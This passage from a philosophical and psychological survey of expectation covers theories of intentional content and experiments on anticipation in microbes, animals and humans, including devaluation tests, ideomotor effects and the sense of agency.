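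If the method works, Chisholm was right that we cannot define "expect" without the other psychological words, but wrong to think that this rules out defining it by how a creature reacts. The method requires everyday psychology to be roughly true, since otherwise no set of states will fit the pattern it describes.

Expecting and wanting have different causes and effects, so we can use the pattern to distinguish them. The pattern is less useful for determining what the states are about, such as whether Jones expects the aunt or her twin sister. If we said that Jones wants to meet the twin and expects her to be at the station, we would predict the same walk, and the rule that true beliefs help people get what they want would fit equally well. The reason to favour the aunt is presumably something like the fact that she wrote the letter. Lewis's followers can include such causes in the pattern,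 but then what Jones expects depends partly on how he came to expect it.

### Function and history

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske gave history a larger part. Their theories bear on a problem that Chisholm raised about Karl, a German speaker. Rudolf Carnap had proposed, in effect, that Karl's word "Hund" applies to whatever meets the condition under which Karl would be willing to use it. But if Karl mistakes a fox for a dog, he is willing to call it "Hund", so the fox meets the condition. It does not help to require only that the condition hold more often than not. If Karl believes in unicorns and once mistakes a horse for one, the horse will satisfy his word for a unicorn. Karl's behaviour includes his mistakes, so we need some way to tell which uses are mistakes.

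Biological functions offer a standard that does not refer to anyone's beliefs. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a diseased heart keeps this function even when it can no longer pump. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that learning can give brain states functions too. Suppose a state of the dog's brain indicates that food is coming, and training gives this state control over the dog's behaviour because of what it indicates. The state's function is then to indicate that food is coming, and it misrepresents the situation if it occurs when no food is coming.

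Millikan put more weight on how other mechanisms or animals use a representation. When a honeybee dances, other bees fly to the place that corresponds to the dance. These flights helped earlier bees survive when there was nectar at that place, so a dance that sends bees to a field without nectar still represents nectar there.

Theories of this kind can explain why the stranger does not fulfil Jones's expectation even though she satisfies him. He is satisfied because he seems to recognise her, and humans presumably have the ability to recognise faces because it helped their ancestors keep track of particular people. When Jones takes the stranger for his aunt, this ability is not doing what it did when it helped them. We can therefore discount his reaction without first saying what he believes, which is the part of Chisholm's circle that troubled Ramsey's defenders.

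But a creature's history does not always determine which object it represents. A frog snaps at small dark things that move. In the past most of these were flies, and the flies were food, so the frog could be representing a fly, food or a moving speck. Suppes's definition had the same problem with meat and its smell. Millikan chooses food, because only food helped the frog's ancestors to survive. Her critics find it strange to say that a frog represents something as food when it snaps just as readily at a pellet.

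Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact copy of him. The copy has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on these theories it expects nothing, even if it walks to a station and looks anxiously at the clock. Millikan accepts this consequence. Someone who rejects it may think that history explains how creatures came to have expectations, but will deny that history is part of what an expectation is.

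Finally, Millikan and Dretske need to explain how abilities with general functions combine to produce an expectation about one woman, one station and the next twenty-five minutes, since natural selection did not equip anyone to expect Jones's aunt in particular. Their theories are most convincing for bees and dogs, and Chisholm had already conceded that simple animal cases might be different.

### Doing without a definition

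Suppes believed that psychologists could make progress without solving any of this. He pointed out that seventeenth-century mechanics could not define Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion, and did not need to. Similarly, researchers had measured degrees of belief by studying how people bet, without considering Brentano's work. They had found, for example, that most people underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

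This is a persuasive account of how sciences develop, and Chisholm gave psychologists no reason to wait for a definition. But it does not show that his thesis is false. The betting example also uses mental vocabulary, since saying that a man overestimates a horse's chances describes what he believes.

Suppes expected that a full behaviourist account of language would eventually deal with belief. He argued that people encode their beliefs in signs, and that we could test whether John believes there are lions in Alaska much as a computer checks a sentence against the information in its memory. But we would first have to know which of John's signs stand for lions. Suppes knew that critics might raise a similar objection to his whole theory, that experimenters need intentional concepts to apply it to what they observe. He admitted that this objection had no simple answer, and thought that a proper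 one would require a detailed theory of how theories relate to experiments.

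## Which living things act on what they anticipate?

Chisholm left open whether his argument applies to simple animals. Bacteria, slime moulds, rats and jays all adjust their behaviour to future events, and experimenters have tested how they do so. To interpret the results, we need an account of what it means to act on an anticipated event. Writers on reflexes, self-guiding machines and living systems have each proposed one.

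### The child and the candle

In the late nineteenth century, many psychologists modelled behaviour in general on the reflex, in which a stimulus excites the senses, the brain processes it, and a movement follows. William James's example was a child who reaches for a candle flame, burns her fingers and pulls her hand back. On the usual analysis, the light is the stimulus for reaching, and the burn is a new stimulus for pulling back.

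The American philosopher John Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), objected that this analysis starts too late. Before the child reaches, she is already looking, which involves moving her eyes, head and body in ways that affect what she sees. While she reaches, she has to keep looking at the candle to guide her arm. After the burn, she sees a light that will hurt if she touches it. Dewey concluded that stimulus and response are parts of a single activity, which he called a circuit, and that psychologists had mistaken one arc of it for the whole.

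Dewey made a similar point about a sudden noise. Someone reading a book experiences it differently from someone keeping watch in a dark place on a lonely night. A physicist could measure the sound without knowing anything about the listener, but we can't say what the noise will make someone do unless we know what they were doing when they heard it.

Dewey also thought that a creature needs to think of what is coming only when it is unsure what to do. When a hen sits on her eggs or a person walks across a floor, each act leads smoothly to the next, and he thought the same description would fit a plant producing seed or a mechanical reaper. But a child who has reached for bright lights before, and has sometimes had fun, sometimes found something to eat and sometimes burned herself, does not know whether to reach for a new one because she does not know what sort of light it is. According to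 Dewey, she must now picture the movements she might make and what each is worth. He offered no experiments, but psychologists later found a way to test a similar distinction in rats, between settled habits and actions that depend on an anticipated result.

### Purpose as feedback

Dewey described purposive activity from the point of view of the creature engaged in it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose from the outside, by how an object's output relates to its input. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

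The paper defines behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose built into the way it works, whereas a clock's movement is orderly but doesn't tend towards any final condition.

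Most purposeful behaviour, on this account, relies on negative feedback. The object uses signals from the goal to detect its error and moves to reduce it. Rosenblueth and his colleagues compared a badly adjusted machine, which overshoots its target and overcorrects more each time, with a patient whose cerebellum is damaged. As the patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast to correct on the way, but it still counts as purposeful, presumably because the frog aims at the fly before striking.

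Rosenblueth and colleagues then ranked behaviour with feedback by how much it predicts. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but there is no evidence that it predicts where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be, which takes first-order prediction because the cat must extrapolate one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that other mammals may be limited to low orders of prediction, and that this may partly explain why human behaviour is so different from theirs.

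Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that on this definition a still object "behaves" if other things move around it. This flaw in the wording barely affects the account of purpose, which covers only objects that supply their own energy. His objection to the word "correlation" is more serious. Ordinarily, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and every process ends with its object in some relation to other things. If we single out one such ending as the goal, we may be relying, without noticing, on what we know about human purposes.

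In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if a mechanism were steering instead of a human driver.

While the man is on the road, perhaps it makes no difference. But a driver can also chase a man who is not there, having mistaken a shadow for him. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon returning to its native stream after the stream has dried up. He argues that such cases defeat any definition of purpose in terms of feedback alone, because a goal that does not exist cannot send back signals. Similarly, Jones's walk to the station to meet his aunt is just as purposeful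 if she has missed her train.

Other philosophers tried to avoid the problem by looking at patterns of behaviour over many occasions. Ernest Nagel required a goal-directed system to reach its end state by various routes and to keep doing so when something disturbs it, as the human body does when it regulates the amount of water in the blood. A marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever we release it, so Nagel needed a further condition to exclude it. Okasha adds that people often change their minds or give up, and this doesn't make their actions less purposeful. He suspects that a tadpole's metamorphosis and a firefly's mating display may have little in common except that both remind us of someone pursuing a goal.

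A thermostat suggests a better answer, because its setting stays the same whether or not the room ever reaches that temperature. Okasha thinks the most promising account of goal-directed processes is that they arise partly from an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal. This account no longer defines purpose by outward behaviour. Taylor's own proposal went further and explained purpose by the agent's desires and beliefs. Long before this exchange, Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had defined purpose as "the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation". This definition fits Jones well, since he takes the road to the station because he expects it to lead to his aunt. But it relies on the word "expectation", which Chisholm could not define by behaviour.

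### Rosen's anticipatory systems

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen was interested in systems that act before an error occurs, unlike feedback, which corrects an error afterward. He defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and changes its state now to suit what the model predicts for later. The model has to run faster than the events it predicts, or its predictions would come too late to be useful.

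Nadin (2003), in *Not Everything We Know We Learned*, sets this definition beside another, in which a future state defines the system's current state. He thinks anticipation is a characteristic of living things and cannot be explained by a simple sequence of cause and effect. One of his examples is the heart, which he says adjusts its rate before a person stands up, so that standing does not upset their blood pressure. Another is someone who starts laughing before a tickler has touched them.

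Neither example requires a cause in the future. The person who laughs can see the hand coming. Even if the heart speeds up first, the brain has already begun to prepare the movement and can signal the heart as well as the legs. The strength of Rosen's definition is that it makes this clear, because the system responds to its model's present prediction, which may be false.

The definition leaves unclear what counts as a model. If any mechanism that exploits a regular link between an early sign and a later event counts, then a tree that sheds its leaves before the frost is an anticipatory system, and the definition is hardly narrower than the broad sense of "anticipation". The definition also does not support Nadin's restriction to living things, since a computer that closes the windows of a greenhouse when it forecasts rain satisfies every clause.

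### Bacteria that respond early

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* exploits regularities in much the same way as the tree. When an animal swallows the bacteria, they first become warmer and then, further along the gut, run short of oxygen. In *Predictive Behavior within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) warmed *E. coli* from 25 to 37 degrees Celsius with plenty of oxygen. The cells reduced the activity of many genes they use to respire with oxygen, much as they do when oxygen falls.

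Heat might have affected those genes through an accident of the cells' chemistry that had nothing to do with the gut. To test this, the experimenters grew the bacteria in conditions where warmth came before a rise in oxygen, the reverse of the usual pattern. Over generations, the link between the two responses weakened. The cells' chemistry evidently did not make the link unavoidable, and natural selection could maintain or remove it.

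*Adaptive Prediction of Environmental Changes by Microorganisms* (Mitchell et al., 2009) reports a similar pattern with sugars. *E. coli* in the gut usually meets lactose before maltose. Lactose switches on some of the genes for using maltose, but maltose does not switch on the genes for using lactose, so the bacteria prepare only for the sugar that usually comes next. This early response had largely disappeared in bacteria that had evolved for about 500 generations with lactose but without maltose. The paper also reports that in yeast, the mild heat early in fermentation protects against a kind of chemical damage that comes later, but the later stress does not protect against heat.

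Tagkopoulos and his colleagues wrote of "internal representations" and compared the process with associative learning, but no individual bacterium learned anything. A cell that had never been in a gut would respond to warmth in the same way, because its ancestors left more descendants by doing so. On Millikan's theory, we could perhaps say that the warmed cell represents a coming fall in oxygen, and misrepresents the situation when the experimenter keeps oxygen high. This adds little to the explanation, since the cell's response to present warmth and its ancestors' history already account for everything it does.

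### Slime moulds that keep time

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell without a nervous system, but it prepares for events based on its recent past. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (2008), Saigusa and colleagues let specimens creep along a narrow lane in warm, damp air (26°C, 90 per cent humidity). Once an hour, the researchers made the air cooler and drier (23°C, 60 per cent humidity) for ten minutes, and the slime moulds slowed down each time. After three cold spells, the researchers kept the air warm and damp, but many of the slime moulds still slowed down when the next cold spell was due.

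They eventually stopped doing this if the air stayed warm. But when the experimenters gave them a single cold spell, some slowed down again about an hour later, as if they had retained some trace of the interval.

Ancestry alone cannot explain the slime mould's response to an interval that the experimenters chose. But Saigusa and his colleagues proposed a mechanism that does not involve representing cold air. In their model, the cell contains many chemical oscillators that run at different speeds. Regular cold spells synchronize the oscillators that have a matching rhythm, and these stay in step for a time after the cold spells stop. When they reach a certain point in their cycle together, the cell slows down. Later they drift out of step and the effect fades. On this explanation, experience has set a rhythm in the slime mould, and the experiment does not require us to add that it expects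 cold air or is disappointed when the air stays warm.

### Testing whether the outcome matters

Animals with nervous systems behave in more elaborate ways, but elaborate behaviour can look planned when it isn't. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders and will take a detour around an obstacle to reach their prey, even if they lose sight of it on the way. They seem to study the ground before they set off. According to Okasha, experiments show that the spider turns according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and that this simple rule leads it along the best route without any planning.

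Anthony Dickinson therefore set out conditions that an experimenter can check. As Okasha explains them, an action is goal-directed only if it depends both on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal and on the causal relation between the action and the outcome. Suppose Jones quarrels bitterly with his aunt the night before her visit and no longer wants to see her. If he was going to the station in order to meet her, he will stay at home the next morning, without first having to make the trip and find it unpleasant.

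Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave rats a test of this kind:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also received another kind of pellet, which came whether they pressed or not.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters made one kind of pellet unattractive by injecting the rats with lithium chloride after they ate it. The injection made them ill, and they came to refuse that food. For some rats this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for others it was the free food.
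3. The experimenters returned the lever and counted how often the rats pressed it, but pressing no longer produced any food.

Rats that had turned against the earned food pressed the lever less than rats that had turned against the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the test that the lever now led to something nasty, because pressing it produced nothing. They had never experienced the lever and the illness together.

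To explain the result, we have to suppose that the rat retained some information about which food came from pressing, and that its new dislike of that food affected its pressing. An older theory of learning held that a reward only strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On this theory, food makes a rat more likely to press when it sees the lever, but the connection contains no information about the food. Making the food unattractive should then have no effect on pressing until the rat presses and receives the food again.

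In a later experiment, Dickinson and his colleagues had rats push a single pole to the left for one food and to the right for another. When one of the foods lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The rats in the earlier experiment may merely have associated the lever with the food, and so found the lever itself less attractive. A similar dislike of the pole could not explain which way these rats pushed, because the same pole produced both foods.

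The new value does not always take effect at once. Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991 that rats that had been ill once after eating a food did not press less for it until they had tasted it again. The rat apparently has to experience the food as unpleasant before its dislike can guide what it does, which is one reason not to imagine a rat thinking the matter through as Jones would.

Okasha considers Dickinson's causal condition too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn how rewards depend on its actions. He asks instead whether behaviour is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible. This standard would admit more animals, but whether an animal meets it depends heavily on how inventive critics are at finding other explanations, as the spiders show. Dickinson's test has the advantage of predicting a particular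 result that a mere connection between lever and pressing would not produce.

### Habits

The same test can show when an action has stopped depending on its outcome. In experiments Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the food lost its value. Rats that had earned 500 kept pressing at about the usual rate, although they would no longer eat the food. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Something similar happens when Jones sets out on a Sunday to buy a newspaper and finds himself halfway to his office.

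Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported the same in people. Their participants pressed buttons for sweet and savoury snacks, some for one day and others over three days. The experimenters then gave them one of the snacks to eat until they were tired of it. Participants trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not.

*Shifting the Balance between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that did not produce this effect. They used several tasks and included an attempt to repeat the experiment with snacks, but longer training never made people less sensitive to the value of the outcome. A larger, preregistered study across four laboratories (Pool and colleagues, 2022) also found no overall effect of the amount of training. Exploratory analyses suggested that longer training made people with low stress more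 habitual, whereas highly stressed people were habitual from the start. That pattern needs a study designed to test it before we can rely on it.

These failures do not show that people have no habits. Three days of pressing buttons is little practice compared with years of driving to work, and people in a laboratory tend to pay attention to what they are doing. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had participants practise which key to press for each symbol, then changed some of the keys. After days of practice, people who had to answer very quickly often pressed the old key, but they avoided the mistake if they had a little more time. This shows that an old response can persist after people learn the correct one, although the experiment did not vary the value of an outcome. Failure on the devaluation test is also ambiguous, because someone who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack may have formed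 a habit or may have misunderstood the instructions.

Nor does a habit imply that the animal expects nothing. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, distinguishes several ways in which behaviour can be for something. Some behaviour has a function that the organism does not represent at all, because its past effects are what preserved it. This is a good description of the bacteria. In other cases the organism follows a rule that includes an expected result:

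condition → action + expected result

A practised driver brakes at a red light without deciding to slow down, but would be alarmed if the car kept going. The expectation lets the driver register success or failure, and success strengthens the rule that links red lights to braking, but the expectation does not select the action. An agent with a true goal instead starts from the desired result, compares it with how things are, and looks for an action that would bring it about.

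Castelfranchi uses rules with expected results to explain how rewards train animals, but the devaluation test suggests that these rules cannot be the whole explanation. If a rat's expectation of food only served to confirm the rule afterwards, it would not affect how much the rat pressed before any food came. A lightly trained rat must therefore be using its information about the outcome to guide its pressing. A heavily trained rat would press just as often for a food it no longer wants, though it may still expect that food and be surprised by its absence.

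### Planning for a later need

A rat that stops pressing is responding to what it wants now. People can also prepare for wants they don't have yet, as when Jones eats a large breakfast but still packs sandwiches for the wait at the station. Some psychologists have held that no other animal can do this.

Scrub jays store food, which makes them good candidates for animals that act on what they anticipate. In *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays*, Raby and colleagues (2007) kept eight jays in cages with a compartment at each end. Over six days, each bird spent three mornings in one compartment, where it got breakfast, and three in the other, where it got none. In the evenings the birds could eat powdered pine nuts, which they could not store. One evening the experimenters gave them whole pine nuts and a place to hide them in each compartment. The jays put about three times as many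 in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast.

The jays had no earlier chance to store food in the compartments, so no reward could have taught them to do it. But they might have associated one compartment with hunger and tended to store food in such places. The researchers tried to address this objection with another experiment, in which the jays always got peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and dog biscuits in the other. When given both foods in the evening, the jays tended to store each food in the compartment where they didn't get it for breakfast. Suddendorf and Corballis (2008), in *New Evidence for Animal Foresight?*, replied that the birds might simply tend to spread each kind of food around. A jay that did this would have a varied breakfast without having thought about the next morning.

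In a related experiment, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) fed jays one of two foods until they were tired of it, then let them store either. Before the jays recovered their stores, the experimenters fed them the other food. At first the birds stored the food they wanted at the time. After one round, they stored more of the food they had just had enough of, which they would want later. So present appetite alone does not control what jays store, although by then the birds had learned from experience which stores were worth having.

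Amodio and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations in a related species, the Eurasian jay. In their procedure, a bird that remembered particular past mornings would store food in different places from a bird that only stored each food where it had been scarce. In both experiments, the jays' choices matched neither prediction, and an even spread over the available places fitted the results best. This makes it harder to build a general theory of planning on the earlier findings in scrub jays, though it does not refute them.

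Ravens have passed planning tests unrelated to storing food. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering*, taught five ravens to open a box by dropping a stone into it. Later, the experimenters showed the birds the box when they had no stone, then took it away. They then offered the ravens a tray holding the stone and several useless objects, and brought the box back about fifteen minutes later. The ravens chose the stone in roughly four out of five trials. They did about as well with a token they could exchange for food, and they still succeeded when they had to wait 17 hours. They also often chose the stone over a small piece of food they could have eaten at once.

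Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017) objected that the stone had become valuable to the ravens during training, because it had led to food many times and the other objects had not. A raven could pick the most valuable object on the tray without thinking about the box. The long wait does not count against this explanation, because it came after the choice. The piece of food does not count against it either, if the ravens had come to value the stone more than a small snack.

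Johan Lind built this idea into a computer simulation in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (2018). Objects and actions in the simulation gain value by leading to food or to other things that already have value. The simulated animals had no representation of a future event, yet they made choices much like those of the ravens, and of apes in similar experiments. The ravens' success is therefore not enough to establish that they plan, though we can't tell from the simulation how they actually choose.

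A better test offers the animal several objects that have all been useful before. In *New Caledonian Crows Plan for Specific Future Tool Use*, Boeckle and colleagues (2020) showed crows a baited device, let them choose among five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that suited the device they had seen over tools that had worked with other devices. A general preference for useful objects cannot explain this. A defender of Lind's approach could say that the crows had learned to respond to each device by choosing a particular tool, and that the effect of seeing the device lasted five minutes.

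Planning would be a greater achievement than passing the devaluation test, but the evidence for it is weaker. *E. coli* and slime moulds adjust their behaviour to the future, but this gives us no reason to suppose that they represent it. Lightly trained rats must represent, in some form, the food that a lever produces. The crows may represent a task they are about to face. To rule out the simpler explanation, though, experimenters would need to change what the later task requires, or how much its reward is worth, after the bird has seen the device and before it chooses a tool.

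## How does an expected effect bring about a movement?

The experiments with devalued food suggest that a rat's information about the food it earns affects how often it presses a lever, but they do not explain how that information can make its paw move. Human action raises the same question. When Jones finds his aunt on the platform and picks up her bag, he is thinking about the bag, not his muscles.

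William James proposed in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that the thought of a movement itself starts the movement. He wrote that "every representation of a movement awakens in some degree the actual movement", and that it does so fully unless an opposing idea is present. *The Case of Watson vs. James* (Cox and Hasselman, 2013) takes this passage as its starting point. James's example was getting out of bed on a freezing morning. We lie there thinking that we ought to get up, but we also think of the cold, and nothing happens. Then our attention wanders to the day ahead, the thought of getting up returns without the thought of the cold, and we find ourselves already standing.

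James added that we need experience before ideas can produce movements in this way. An infant's arm has to move by accident before the infant can have an idea of how moving it feels.

Psychologists call this the ideomotor principle, and they now usually hold that effects outside the body, such as a sound or a light, can also select a movement. Ahrens, Liesefeld and colleagues (2026) write in *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning* that most psychologists dismissed the principle in the first half of the twentieth century, and that Anthony Greenwald later revived it. In the modern version, a person first learns, often by chance, that a movement has a certain effect. Later, thinking of the effect activates the movement. For example, once someone has learned which switch lights the hall, thinking of the light is enough to send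 their hand to that switch.

The second step uses the learned link in reverse. When the person learned it, the light followed the movement, but now the idea of the light has to lead to the movement. Experimenters have therefore looked for signs that such links work backwards.

### Tones and the keys that produced them

Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel published the best-known test in 2001. Participants pressed a left or right key about 200 times, choosing freely each time. One key always produced a high tone and the other a low tone, but participants were told the tones were irrelevant. In the test phase, some participants had to respond to each tone with the key that had produced it, and others had to use the opposite key. The first group responded faster. In other experiments, participants could respond with either key and tended to choose the one that had produced the tone.

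Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022), in *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, repeated one of the free-choice experiments in four German laboratories. On half of the test trials a bell told participants not to respond, which discouraged them from choosing a key before they heard the sound. The 110 people in the analysis chose the key that had produced the tone 57.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The standardised effect was about half as large as in the original (0.49 against 0.94). Reaction times hardly differed, at 671 milliseconds for choices that matched the earlier pairing and 675 for those that did not.

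Individual rates of matching choices varied widely around the average, from 25 to 99 per cent. Seven participants matched more than 90 per cent of the time, which suggests that they were following a rule such as "high tone, so right key". Someone following such a rule has learned what the key does, but the tone has not triggered the key press in the way James described. After Janczyk and colleagues excluded such participants, the average rate fell to 54.7 per cent, still above chance.

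For this reason Ahrens and colleagues preferred to measure reaction times in a task that gives participants no choice of key. In their first experiment, 30 people freely pressed two keys, one of which produced a picture of a banana and the other a picture of a pig. In the test phase, one of the pictures appeared just before a rectangle lit up on the left or right, and participants had to press the key on that side. If seeing the banana activates the keypress that used to produce it, people should then make that keypress sooner. They took 355 milliseconds when the picture matched the key and 354 when it did not. In a second experiment, each press continued to produce its picture during the test phase, which should have strengthened the link. Participants were then slower when the picture matched, at 370 milliseconds against 353.

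A third experiment stayed closer to an earlier study by Esser and colleagues and did find an advantage (435 milliseconds against 448). But during its learning phase, a lit rectangle indicated which of four keys to press. Each rectangle regularly came before a particular picture, so participants could have linked the picture with the rectangle instead of with their own movement.

The third experiment also had more keys and fewer learning trials than the others, so we cannot be certain that the rectangles made the difference. And the first result was only ambiguous evidence against an effect by the criterion that Ahrens and colleagues had set in advance. Still, seeing the effect did not help people move in the first two experiments, even though nearly everyone could say afterwards which key had produced which picture. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that once people know what a movement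 does, seeing its effect automatically prompts the movement.

### Did the tone select the movement?

Even if the advantage were reliable, it might not show how people normally select their movements. The ideomotor principle is about people who think of an effect they want to produce, but these experiments present the effect to them. A tone might set off a movement that it has accompanied before, as the bell sets off salivation in Pavlov's dog.

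Cox and Hasselman made this objection precise by noticing that the finger presses the key before the tone sounds and releases it afterward. Participants could therefore learn an ordinary link from a stimulus, the tone, to the response that follows it, the release.

In the first experiment, a compatible tone sped up both the press and the release by about 14 or 15 milliseconds. When participants then had to either press a key and hold it down, or start with both keys down and release one, the differences shrank to 5 or 6 milliseconds and were no longer statistically significant. In a final experiment, 120 participants pressed and released keys normally during learning, but made only one of the two movements in the test. People who had to release a key were faster when the tone had previously gone with that key, but people who had to press one were not.

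The ideomotor account predicts the opposite pattern, since the press is the movement that produced the tone. But each of the four groups had only 30 people, and the crucial differences were barely significant, so the result needs an independent repetition. The experiment does establish that researchers cannot assume a tone's influence on a key press depends on a memory of having produced the tone.

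### Effects that have not happened yet

In an experiment published in 2001, Wilfried Kunde avoided presenting the effect beforehand. Ten participants pressed one of a row of four keys according to the colour of a circle, and each press lit up one of four squares on the screen. In one half of the experiment the square was in the same position as the key, and in the other half it was two places away. Participants responded more slowly when the square was going to light up in a different position, even though it lit up only after they had responded.

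When Janczyk and colleagues repeated this with 120 people, those who began with the matching arrangement took 650 milliseconds when the squares matched and 671 when they didn't. Those who began with the other arrangement took 620 and 628. The average difference was 15 milliseconds, and the standardised effect was 0.33, compared with 0.96 in Kunde's small sample.

Kunde found similar results with other features. People who had to press a key softly or forcefully responded faster if a soft press produced a quiet tone and a forceful press a loud one. Kunde (2003) varied how long the tones lasted and found that their duration mattered even when a cue told participants in advance which response to make. Part of the effect must therefore arise after people have decided what to do, while they are starting the movement.

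The objection about cues doesn't apply to these experiments, as *The Activation of Effect Codes in Response Preparation* points out, but they cover only cases in which the movement and its effect share some feature, such as position or loudness. Most effects don't resemble the movements that produce them, as with the sound of a doorbell and pushing its button. Experimenters can test such arbitrary effects by teaching people what each key does and then having them hold a response ready until a signal appears. Participants in one such experiment started sooner if the signal resembled the effect their response was about to produce. This advantage disappeared when their responses no longer had any effects.

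So people anticipate the effects of what they are about to do, and this influences how they do it. The ideomotor principle, which Kunde, Koch and Hoffmann (2004) describe as a radical view, makes the stronger claim that we can select or start an action intentionally only by anticipating its sensory effects. A delay of 15 milliseconds in a response that takes more than 600 does not come close to establishing this. In the replication, the fastest fifth of responses also showed no reliable effect of where the square would appear. If participants could select a key only by thinking of its square, these responses should have shown the effect too.

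Defenders of the radical view can answer that the squares were irrelevant to the task. Perhaps participants chose a key by anticipating how pressing it would feel, and the squares were a minor addition. Janczyk and colleagues mention that people may draw on such bodily effects, and other research suggests that external effects have more influence when they matter to the task. But this answer makes the radical view hard to test, because every voluntary movement has some bodily effect a defender could cite.

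A similar difficulty affects newer work on how people carry out movements. *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies* reports that people hold a key down longer when it produces a longer, irrelevant tone. When the instructions specify a short or a long press, the bias can reverse, perhaps because people correct for their tendency to copy the tone. This explanation is plausible, but it lets the theory accommodate a bias in either direction.

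### Checking the result

The ideomotor principle concerns how a desired effect leads to a movement. Many researchers think the brain also does the reverse, using a mechanism they call a forward model to predict the effect from the movement it has ordered.

Suppose that Jones believes his aunt's bag is full of books, but it is nearly empty. When he lifts it, his arm flies up. He had prepared for a heavy load, and it takes a moment before information from his hand and eyes can correct the movement. If the brain relied only on this feedback, it would always be reacting to where the arm was a moment ago. A forward model reduces the problem as follows:

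1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of the command to the forward model.
2. The forward model predicts what the movement will feel and look like.
3. The brain compares the prediction with what the senses report.
4. A small difference needs no response, while a large one leads to a correction, or suggests that something outside the body has interfered.

Hermann von Helmholtz described a simple demonstration of this in the nineteenth century. If you look from one side of a room to the other, the image sweeps across your retina but the room seems to stay still. If you gently push the side of your eyeball with a finger, the room seems to move. The modern explanation is that the brain can use its command to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift, but it doesn't have the usual command when a finger moves the eye.

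People also find it hard to tickle themselves. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and her colleagues had participants move a lever that made a robot stroke their other hand. The touch did not tickle much when the robot copied the movement immediately. It felt more ticklish when the robot lagged by a fraction of a second, presumably because the touch no longer came at the predicted moment.

Ziessler and Nattkemper (2011) list three ways people could use anticipated effects to control an action. They could select a movement by thinking of its effect, test the chosen movement before starting it by predicting what it would do, and use the same prediction to monitor the movement as it happens. Evidence that people anticipate an effect is therefore not enough to show that they selected the movement by anticipating it. The people in Kunde's experiment might have chosen a key because of the colour and then hesitated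 when they predicted where the square would light up.

### The sense of having done something

When the prediction and the feedback match, we usually take ourselves to have produced the result. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, which *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* defines as our experience of starting our actions and controlling their outcomes. On one influential account, the match produces this sense. The account fits cases in which something goes wrong. If another passenger jogs Jones's elbow, his arm moves in a way that was not predicted from any command he gave, and he does not feel that he moved it.

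However, a match between expectation and event is not enough to produce a sense of agency. Jones can predict exactly when the station clock will strike without feeling that he makes it strike. The prediction has to come from his own command. A mismatch does not always rule out a sense of agency either, since Jones knows that he lifted the empty bag even though the result surprised him. The comparison probably contributes to the sense of agency alongside what people know about the situation and what they meant to do.

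Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but people may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure called intentional binding. As *Beyond the “urge to move”* explains, participants watch a fast-moving clock hand and report when they pressed a key or when they heard a tone. If the press causes the tone, they report the press as later, and the tone as earlier, than when each occurs alone, so the two events seem closer together than they were. Early studies found no such shift when a device moved the participant's finger or when magnetic stimulation of the brain made it twitch, so binding seemed to depend on acting intentionally. *Distracted to a fault* describes how the measure then spread through psychology as an implicit sign of the sense of agency.

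Later findings weakened this interpretation. According to *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, binding also occurs when people watch someone else act, and when the interval before the effect is unpredictable or longer than a second. A forward model could hardly explain these results, since an observer issues no command and such models predict events over much shorter periods. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* reports an experiment in which binding required an action but did not depend on predicting its effect.

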